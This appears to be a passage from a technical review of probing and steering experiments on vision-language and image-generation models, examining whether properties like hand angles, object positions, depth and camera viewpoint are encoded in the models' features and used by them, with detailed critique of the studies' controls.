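The poor readings in the middle layers may partly come from a lack of data, since the dataset's 1,000 images leave each probe only 750 training tokens of 768 numbers each. A nonlinear probe might also have found more. The other half of the mismatch, that a count can be readable but have no effect, is more certain. The same problem could affect depth probes, because the layer where a property is easiest to read may be one where the model no longer needs it.

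### Hand angles in features and in text

Researchers can compare a vision-language model's written answers with a probe's estimates. Shkolnikov (2026) did this for photographs of hands, estimating how far each finger bends, averaged over its three joints. A linear probe trained on 6,400 photographs, using features from the image encoder SigLIP 2, had an average error of 6.1°. The best written answers, from a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, had an error of 20.0°.

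Those figures come from two different models. Within the Qwen model, the probe's error was 7.3°, which reduces the gap from a factor of 3.3 to 2.7. The probe also had a large advantage, because it was trained on thousands of labelled hands while the prompt contained three examples. Without examples, the error in the written answers was 39.3°, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 139.3°.

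The best written answers had an average error of 20.0°. Always guessing each finger's average angle would do better, with an error of at most 14° based on the spread of angles Shkolnikov reports. The larger error may be mostly due to the model giving numbers in the wrong range. The model could still rank straight and bent fingers correctly, which average error doesn't measure.

Training small LoRA adapters on 2,000 photographs reduced the error in the text to 7.5° for Qwen and 6.5° for Gemma 3, about the same as the probes' error on those models. Shkolnikov infers that the features already contained the angles and the models had not learned to put them into words. That is plausible, but the training also taught the models the scale and may have taught them to compute the angles better. The adapted models still explained less of the variance than the probes did, with an R² of 0.30 against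 0.44 for Qwen and 0.40 against 0.51 for Gemma.

### Steering an object's coordinates

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, looked for representations of objects' 3D positions inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They rendered short videos of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders placed at random on a floor. Averaging the features of "red cube" over many scenes should preserve its colour and shape but remove its position. Subtracting the directions that these averages span leaves features that match the layout of the scene more closely.

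To test whether the model uses this information, they fitted a linear probe W to predict the three coordinates at layer 12 of Qwen. They then found a vector that raises the probe's reading of x, the sideways coordinate, without changing the other two, and added it to an object's tokens. For comparison, they added a vector v of the same length that satisfies W · v = 0. The reading of x moved in the intended direction in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for the comparison vector. The trials covered 15 objects in five scenes.

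Wang and Gao call this the strongest causal evidence in their study that the model uses the subspace. But they measured the probe's reading, and they had chosen one vector because it changes that reading and the other because it doesn't. They made the edit just before layer 12, so the model did some processing between the edit and the reading, and the reading moved by only about a third of the intended amount. These results don't show that the edit affects the model's answers. A direct test would have been to ask the model, before and after the edit, whether the red cube is left of the blue sphere.

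Wang and Gao did measure answers in another experiment, in which they changed the scenes instead of the features. Swapping the objects' colours changed 41.0% of the model's answers about which of two objects was closer to a third, while swapping their positions changed 48.6%. They conclude that the answers depend heavily on colour. However, the questions identify objects by colour, so even a model that located every object perfectly would change many of its answers after a colour swap. The magenta object would be somewhere else, which may change the correct answer, and a "magenta cube" may no longer exist.

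Scrambling the positions changed only 7.3% of the model's answers to questions such as whether the yellow cylinder is left of the red one, although it must have reversed the correct answer to many of them. The model seems to hardly use the layout for these questions, regardless of how much of it a probe can read.

### A blank image in place of the photograph

An edit can improve a model's answers even when the improvement doesn't depend on the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective, and are sorted into left or right, above or below, and front or back. A linear probe could read all three distinctions from the model's features, above or below most accurately.

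The model itself answered only 58.5% of above-or-below questions correctly. To strengthen the signal, the researchers picked the 64 neurons that best separated the two answers, summed their activity with the appropriate signs, and added a multiple of the matching direction to layers 20 to 24. Accuracy rose to 79%, and answers about left and right hardly changed. The same edit in early layers had no effect.

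Then they repeated everything with a plain grey image. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The wrong image is a real photograph from another question of the same type.

| | Probe (%) | Correct image (%) | Grey image (%) | Wrong image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
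| Front or back | 77.2 | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 |

For above or below, the edit raised the score by 19 points with the grey image and 21 with the photograph, so it amplified something that didn't come from the photograph.

Liao and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "above". The model does have that habit, as it is right about 99% of the time when the answer is "above" and 40% when it is "below". But a fixed habit alone would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model reaches 70%. The rest presumably comes from the wording, since the names of two objects, such as a lamp and a rug, suggest which is higher. The probe's 94% may also come partly from the wording. Training a probe on the grey-image runs would show whether it does.

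The same model does use the image for simpler questions. On What'sUp, a set of photographs of paired objects, it correctly identified whether one object was on or under another 99.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when it was given the wrong photograph.

#### Depth with the wrong sign

On front-or-back questions, unusually, the model did worse with the photograph than without it. Steering the model by adding the direction that the probe associates with one answer also made it less likely to give that answer. In six families of models, the researchers found similar below-chance scores in most of the larger models. They argue that the models extract depth correctly but then use it with the wrong sign. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the features by about 180° within a plane raised accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%.

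The explanation may be that "in front of" is ambiguous, since it can mean nearer to the camera or further ahead of it. If the benchmark's labels follow one meaning and the models the other, a model that estimates depth well will score below chance, return to chance with a grey image and respond to steering in reverse. Better models would also score worse, as happens in the InternVL3 family, where accuracy falls from 38.1% to 28.2% between the 2-billion and 14-billion versions. Liao and colleagues suspect a clash of conventions too. Accuracy was still 32.7% when they reworded the answers as "closer" and "farther", but this doesn't rule out a clash if the reworded answers inherited the original labels. On another benchmark, the same model chose the object closer to the camera correctly 72.8% of the time. Comparing the labels with measured distances would show which meaning the labels follow.

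A grey image is also a limited control. It removes depth and every depth cue together, so it can show that an answer depends on the picture, but not that it depends on distance rather than height in the frame. Showing that requires scenes in which the cues conflict.

### What an edit has to change

To show that a model uses a property, then, an edit has to move the model's own answer in the predicted direction. It has to do so by more than an equally large edit along other directions or in other tokens, and the effect should depend on the image. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, come closer to this than the coordinate experiment does. They asked ten vision-language models which quarter of the picture an object was in, and averaged the features of the object's word for each quarter. Then they steered with the difference:

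h′ = h + α (C_target − C_source)

where C is the average for a quarter and α was usually 5. In the middle layers of all ten models, this made the target answer more common than a random vector of the same length did, by 8 to 33 percentage points at the best layer. Steering along the wrong axis or in unrelated tokens had almost no effect. Nor did steering in the first few layers, even though the averages already differed there.

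When the models wrote out full answers, steering towards wrong quarters lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points in nine of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 74.2% to 53.6%. The exception, Janus-Pro, kept its accuracy, even though with one prompt the edit affected its immediate choice of letter more than any other model's. So an effect on the next-word scores doesn't guarantee an effect on the finished answer.

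With α = 5, the edits also move a token five times as far as the average difference between two quarters of the picture, probably well outside the range of real features. Wang and Xu report that the effect grows steadily from α = 1, but the edit at that natural size is the most informative about ordinary use. The edits also test position in the frame rather than a property of the scene.

Zou and Marttinen ran the most relevant experiment on depth itself. In the scenes where apparent size or height misled the models, they added the probe's depth direction to the two objects' tokens, with the sign set by what the probe read from the model. This corrected some of the wrong answers without retraining, and they compared it with edits along other directions and in other tokens. The result shows that editing along this direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it, because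 the model's original answers in these scenes contradicted the probe's reading. The doubt about fog and lighting in their rendered rooms also applies to this direction.

#### Comparing the edit with a real change

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column numbers that the image encoder attaches to its patches, so that column w of W became W − 1 − w, and left the pixels unchanged. This edit has an exact counterpart in mirroring the photograph itself, so they could compare the edited model with the unedited model on a mirrored photograph. If the model takes left and right from the column numbers, the answers should match.

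It did on 84% to 93% of left–right questions, depending on the model. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct for both the original and the flipped image, so the left–right information comes almost entirely from the encoder.

Even this agreement overstates the result. There are only two possible answers, so anything that confuses the model will sometimes produce the "mirrored" one, and shifting the columns by half the picture also reversed most answers. Cui and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns at random and compared the shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects with those that kept it. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the order was reversed. That difference is the part of the effect that depends on the objects' positions, and the rest is disruption.

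Scrambling the row numbers also weakened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's tendency to judge objects higher in the picture as farther away, so at least some of its depth answers depend on height in the frame. The effect was smaller in the 3-billion-parameter version and didn't appear on a second benchmark.

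## Viewing direction: reading it beyond the training cameras, and editing it

Most of the studies described so far apply one or two tests to a scene factor. Ding tests whether the direction from which the camera views a pair of objects can be decoded, whether decoding still works beyond the range of the training cameras, and whether the direction can be edited. Viewing direction is a useful choice because it depends on the camera's position in the scene, not on the appearance of any one object.

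### Two spheres that stay in place

Each scene contains a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, with one light and cast shadows. For every camera position, the renderer sets the focal length and camera orientation so that the spheres' centres fall on the same two pixels. This prevents the centres' positions in the image from being used to predict the viewing direction. Only the spheres' apparent sizes, the shading, the shadows and the look of the floor change between views.

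These remaining cues carry a lot of information about the viewing direction α, which is 0° when the camera looks straight across the line between the spheres. Suppose the spheres are 3 metres apart and the camera is level with them, 4 metres from their midpoint. At 0°, the camera is 4.3 metres from each sphere, so they appear equally large. After moving 60° round the pair, it is 2.8 metres from one and 5.4 metres from the other, so the nearer sphere looks about 1.9 times as wide.

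Keeping the pixel positions fixed also forces the camera to roll. Seen from behind, the red sphere would normally swap sides with the blue one, so it can stay on the left only if the picture is upside down. The tilt of the picture is therefore another cue to α.

Ding rendered 48 scenes: 33 for training, 7 for validation and 8 for testing. In each scene, the camera follows six circles that pass through both spheres when seen from above, and four ellipses around the pair, with 14 views per path. Ding trained the probes only on views from the circles, using features from eight frozen models (four diffusion generators, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP). Averaging the tokens in a small square at the centre of each sphere gives two feature vectors, a and b. The squares contain no floor, but attention may have brought information about it into their tokens.

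### One plane for all scenes

A decoder can recover α however the model stores it. Ding also tests a more specific hypothesis, that the features move in a single two-dimensional plane as the camera goes round. Let h be the difference a − b, minus its average along the path. The model is

h(α) ≈ W · (cos α, sin α)

where W has two columns, w₁ and w₂, and is the same for every scene. At 0° the features should lie at w₁, at 90° at w₂ and at 180° at −w₁. Because W predicts features from the label, it is an activation pattern rather than a set of probe weights, which makes it a better choice of direction for an edit.

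In PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer with 28 blocks, the plane explains 42% of the variance in h after block 5, 71% after block 6 and 52% after block 7. Changing the prompt hardly affects these figures. However, they cover only the part of the features that changes along a path. Most of the total variance comes from differences between scenes, and the plane explains 14% of the total.

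The same plane works across scenes with different sphere sizes and spacings. A plane within a single scene would be unremarkable, as Ding points out, because any feature that varies smoothly as the camera circles has a cosine and a sine component. But a shared plane alone doesn't show that the model represents an angle, because an image cue that changes with α in the same way in every scene would also produce one.

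Ding describes the plane as relational because a plane fitted to one sphere's features explains only 5% of their variance. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 47% of variance explained when the model predicts a and b side by side. This second fit treats each sphere's features separately, so direction must explain much more than 5% of the variance for at least one sphere.

### Inside and outside the fitted range

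The central test uses the ellipses. The training circles pass through the spheres, so they reach the far side of the pair only at close range, and part of each ellipse lies where no training camera was placed. Ding measures the distance from each test camera to the nearest training camera, in units of the gap between the spheres. A view counts as within coverage if this distance is below 0.25 (200 views) and as outside coverage if it is 0.5 or more (203 views).

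The comparison is again with the MLP that receives only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. The models' probes are linear and predict cos α and sin α from a single image. The table shows the average error in degrees. Guessing gives an error of 90°, and a higher error means the predictions tend to point the opposite way.

| Source of the prediction | Shared plane, R² | Error within coverage | Error outside coverage |
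|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.71 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.68 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| MAE | 0.53 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | 0.41 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Measured outlines and shadows, MLP | – | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Measured outlines, linear | – | 9.3 | 101.6 |

The MLP matches the best models within the training cameras' coverage, but outside it the MLP is off by 63°, while seven of the eight models have errors of about 6° to 8°. Linear probes on the models' input embeddings also fail there, with errors of 73° to 98°, so extrapolation depends on the layers after the input. The training goal seems to have little effect. Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane but extrapolates worst, so a strong plane doesn't guarantee a good probe.

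This is better evidence than ordinary decoding that the features hold more than a few simple measurements. But it doesn't show that the viewing direction α can't be recovered from those measurements. An MLP fitted to one range of inputs often fails on another, whereas the equations of perspective might still give α. A network with random weights would be a useful extra control, because a linear map from thousands of arbitrary image features might also extrapolate better than an MLP on a handful of measurements.

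Every view outside the training cameras' coverage also differs in elevation from all training views taken from similar directions, so the test can't separate the effect of a new position from that of a new elevation. These views are new to the probe, but the models' pretraining data may include many similar ones.

### Cylinders, cubes and household objects

Ding then rendered the same camera positions with other objects, lights, colours and floors, and fitted new probes to each set. In one set of cubes, the faces line up with the pair, so the same face always goes with the same α. In the other, the faces line up with fixed compass directions, while the pair's orientation varies between scenes. The table gives errors in degrees inside and outside coverage.

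| Scenes | PixArt-α, within | PixArt-α, outside | DINOv2, within | DINOv2, outside | Measurements, within | Measurements, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Cylinders | 3.0 | 67.8 | 1.2 | 54.6 | 2.6 | 86.5 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 3.5 | 34.3 | 2.3 | 69.5 | 3.6 | 67.6 |
| Cubes aligned with the compass | 4.1 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 79.1 |
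| Spheres, varied light | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 67.5 |
| Spheres, varied colours | 9.8 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Spheres, varied floors | 9.7 | 39.8 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Everything varied | 17.1 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 34.3 | 8.2 | 76.5 |
| Scanned household objects | 22.7 | 94.4 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 42.2 |

Cylinders give the most accurate probes within coverage but some of the least accurate outside it. Ding suggests that the visible top of a cylinder is a reliable cue to α among the training cameras but also changes with elevation, so a probe that uses it fails at new elevations. A depth probe that relies on height in the frame has the same problem. This explanation also implies that spheres give good results partly because they lack such a misleading cue.

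The plane in PixArt-α is more stable than the probes. Its orientation barely changes with new lights or floors. On scenes with varied colours, the plane fitted to the original spheres explains 51% of the variance, compared with 52% for a plane fitted to the varied-colour scenes themselves. But varied floors raise the probe's error outside the training cameras' coverage from 6.5° to 39.8°. The probe can use any feature that helps on the training cameras, including features outside the plane.

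Scanned objects are the most realistic case, and no model has a meaningful plane shared across them. The best R² is 0.14, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each pair of objects still has its own plane, which explains about a quarter of the variance in PixArt-α. This is roughly what one would expect, because the objects stand at random angles, so the same α shows the handle of one mug and the back of another. Probes fitted within a single scene are accurate to a few degrees within the range of views the training cameras cover, and fail outside it.

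Some models do better than the table suggests. On scanned objects outside coverage, Stable Diffusion 1.5's error is only 14° and MAE's is about 20°. Averaging over a larger square lowers DINOv2's error from 47.5° to 28.2°. However, the ranking of the models is uncertain because there are only eight test scenes.

Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, make this kind of transfer the criterion for a true camera variable. They study networks that learn without camera labels to redraw a scene from another position. Such a network compresses the camera's movement into a code, which should produce the same movement in any scene. Codes from two earlier systems, RayZer and RUST, fail this test. The paper attributes the failure to training with several input views, which lets the code describe how to blend those views instead of how the camera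 moved.

Their own network, XFactor, starts from two images at a time and trains on transfer directly. It takes a code from one pair of images, A, and uses it to predict the second image of another pair, B, from the first:

loss = difference(B₂, Render(B₁, Code(A₁, A₂)))

Both pairs must show the same camera movement. To get such pairs from ordinary video, Mitchel and colleagues hide complementary parts of the same two frames, so the pairs share the movement but very few pixels. The resulting codes transfer between scenes without any built-in camera geometry. Forcing the code into the standard mathematical form of a camera movement made transfer worse. A network can therefore learn a transferable camera code from images alone, but this one needed a training goal designed for that purpose, which none of Ding's eight models had.

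### Removing the plane from PixArt-α

To test whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding edited the features at block 6 while the model processed 672 test views, changing only the tokens in the two squares. One edit replaced the tokens' coordinates in the plane with their training average, and another reversed their direction. Decoders trained on unedited features then estimated α at later blocks. The table shows their average error in degrees.

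| Edit at block 6 | Block 7 | Block 12 | Block 27 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Remove the plane | 36.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Remove the two strongest other directions | 8.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Remove six other directions with similar variance | 8.8 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Remove a random plane | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Turn the plane by 180° | 95.2 | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| Turn a random plane by 180° | 27.1 | 14.7 | 11.0 |

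Removing the six other directions barely affects the reading of α, even though they hold slightly more variance than the plane. This makes them much stronger controls than a single random direction. Ding concludes that direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane.

The jump from 7° to 37° is weaker evidence for this than it seems. As with Sanghavi's patches, an edit at block 6 stays in the token and reaches block 7 even if block 7 doesn't use the plane. The block-6 coordinates still encode α cleanly in every later block, so the later decoders probably rely on them. Refitting the decoders would show how much information the edit really removed.

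By the last block, the error has fallen back to 13°, and after the 180° turn the decoders' estimates drift back towards the original direction. Later blocks evidently restore it from features that the edit did not change, perhaps those of the floor and shadows.

Removing the plane also has a limited effect on what the model draws. It changes PixArt-α's noise prediction about a quarter as much as removing the six other directions does.

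### Asking for a different view

For the test on finished pictures, Ding ran the generator's sampling process backwards from rendered test images. This gives a noisy latent from which the model should regenerate the same image. The model faithfully regenerated only 8 of the 16 images, and the results cover those eight.

During regeneration, the edit set the plane to a new direction at every denoising step, in blocks 2 to 12. If c is the current position in the plane, α₀ the original direction and Δ the requested turn, the edit adds

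W · [(cos(α₀ + Δ), sin(α₀ + Δ)) − c]

to the tokens in the two squares. Ding then looked up which render of the same scene most resembled the new picture.

For a requested turn of 90°, the view moved by 1.9° on average and by 7.2° at most. For 180°, the average was 1.0°. The edits changed the spheres' material, their shadows and the texture of the floor instead. The spheres' relative size depends directly on the camera. In the true renders of a 90° turn, the area of the blue sphere relative to the red one typically falls by 61%, but in the edited pictures it rose by about 7%.

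A second method changed the latent image rather than the hidden features. At each step, it adjusted the latent image along the gradient that moves a probe's reading towards the target. At a high strength, the reading came within 10° of the target, but the camera did not move and the spheres changed colour.

### Why didn't the view turn?

Ding's explanation is that the evidence for viewpoint is spread over the floor, shadows and background, where a code at the spheres can't reach it. The gradient supports this. The spheres cover 5% of the latent but receive 42% of the gradient, 14 times as much per unit area as the floor and background. Repainting the spheres is the easiest way to change the reading.

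However, that gradient comes from a probe that reads only the spheres, so it was bound to concentrate there. The two squares cover about 1% of the picture. PixArt-α might have no single quantity that sets the viewpoint, or it might store copies of the viewpoint in tokens all over the picture, in which case the edit left nearly all of them unchanged. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

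#### Edits that reach the whole picture

Work on camera control suggests that it matters how much of the frame an edit covers. *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (Hou and Rupprecht, 2026) turns the camera in frozen video generators without any training. The method estimates a depth map and calculates where each point would appear from the new camera. During roughly the first fifth of denoising, it shifts the model's current estimate of the whole frame to match, and the generator fills in the rest. The method's rotation error was 2.95, compared with 2.73 to 3.23 for three specialised systems, but its error in camera position was larger than theirs.

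So a frozen generator can follow a new camera when the edit covers the frame. But where everything goes is calculated outside the model, so the result shows that the generator can complete a scene from a new viewpoint without showing that it has an internal variable for the camera.

Kneifl and colleagues found a similar split between local and global information in video generators. Tokens on and around a moving ball, 1–2% of the total, gave better readings of its speed and of gravity than an average over all tokens. But the edit that reversed the ball's direction used a separate vector for every token in the video. Editing only the tokens that give good readings of a property may therefore not be enough to change it. The depth edits in Stable Diffusion, which did move objects, also covered the whole grid.

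A model must be able to use the camera signal as well as receive it at every patch. *VD3D* (2024), a method for adding camera control to a video transformer, normally gives each patch a description of its own line of sight and trains new attention layers to use it. In the paper's tests, simply adding these descriptions to the patches gave almost no control. Adding the camera's position and orientation to one shared context vector didn't work either.

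#### A single word that moves the camera

Viewpoint can be changed through the prompt, which is the best evidence that it is not too spread out to control. Burgess, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2023), in *Viewpoint Textual Inversion*, kept Stable Diffusion frozen and trained a small network to turn a camera position into an artificial word. Adding this word to the prompt changes the viewpoint of the picture. As few as three photographs with known cameras were enough to train the network on one scene, and its words also worked for positions between the training cameras.

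A word can control viewpoint, at least within a particular scene, because every part of the picture attends to the prompt. But a word trained on one scene didn't work beyond the range of its training cameras or in other scenes. Training on up to about 100 scenes helped with both, though the word then also carried over some of the training images' style. Burgess and colleagues take this as evidence for a general control of viewpoint. The small network may also have learned some of the mapping itself, since it produces a different word for each layer and noise step.

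With fine-tuning, the control generalises better. Lu, Fowlkes and Berg (2026), in *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens*, trained a generator together with a camera token that receives the horizontal angle as a sine and a cosine, the same form as Ding's plane. The average error in that angle was 18°, compared with 31° for Compass Control, an earlier system that limits its camera token's influence to the region around the object. On a more varied set of objects, the errors were 19° and 37°. Lu and colleagues argue that such a limit can keep a model from relating the viewpoint to the whole scene, but the two systems also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect. The control may also have been added by the fine-tuning.

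#### Too late, or out of the ordinary

The edit may also have come too late in denoising. Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024), in *AC3D*, found that the slow, large-scale motion typical of a moving camera was present in a video generator after about 4% of denoising. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations. Its answers about textures and colours improved a lot after step 6 of 28, but those about viewpoint and layout improved relatively little.

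Ding's edits started at step 800 of 1,000, or about 0.96 on the scale Bahmani and colleagues use, where 1 is pure noise. At that noise level, their generator had already determined the large-scale motion. Kneifl and colleagues began from pure noise and stopped at about 0.91. Starting from an inverted image makes the problem worse, because the inverted latent was built to reproduce the original view. Editing a fresh generation from its first step would be a fairer test.

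The edit's position in the network is a less likely cause. Bahmani and colleagues read the camera best from blocks 13 to 21 of 32, but control worked better when they fed the camera into only the first eight. Ding's edits also began early in the network.

Alternatively, the edited features may have been unlike any the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push features outside their natural range. This can be harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, or it can trigger processing the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful edits worked for the right reason. Both papers mainly study edits that seem to succeed, but an unnatural edit can also fail or have unrelated effects,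 such as changing the material.

In Ding's edit, the position in the plane is the one expected for a real view from the new direction, but the rest of each token, and nearly all of the picture, still fits the old view. That combination is abnormal. The requested picture is also odd, because a 180° turn with both spheres held in place means an upside-down scene, which a generator trained on ordinary pictures is unlikely to produce.

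Because the spheres' centres stay at the same pixels, a researcher could test several of these explanations together. They could render the scene from the new direction, run it through PixArt-α and copy the resulting natural tokens into the same places in the original run. They could then enlarge the copied area from the two squares to the whole spheres, their shadows and the floor. The point at which the view began to turn would show how much of the picture has to change.
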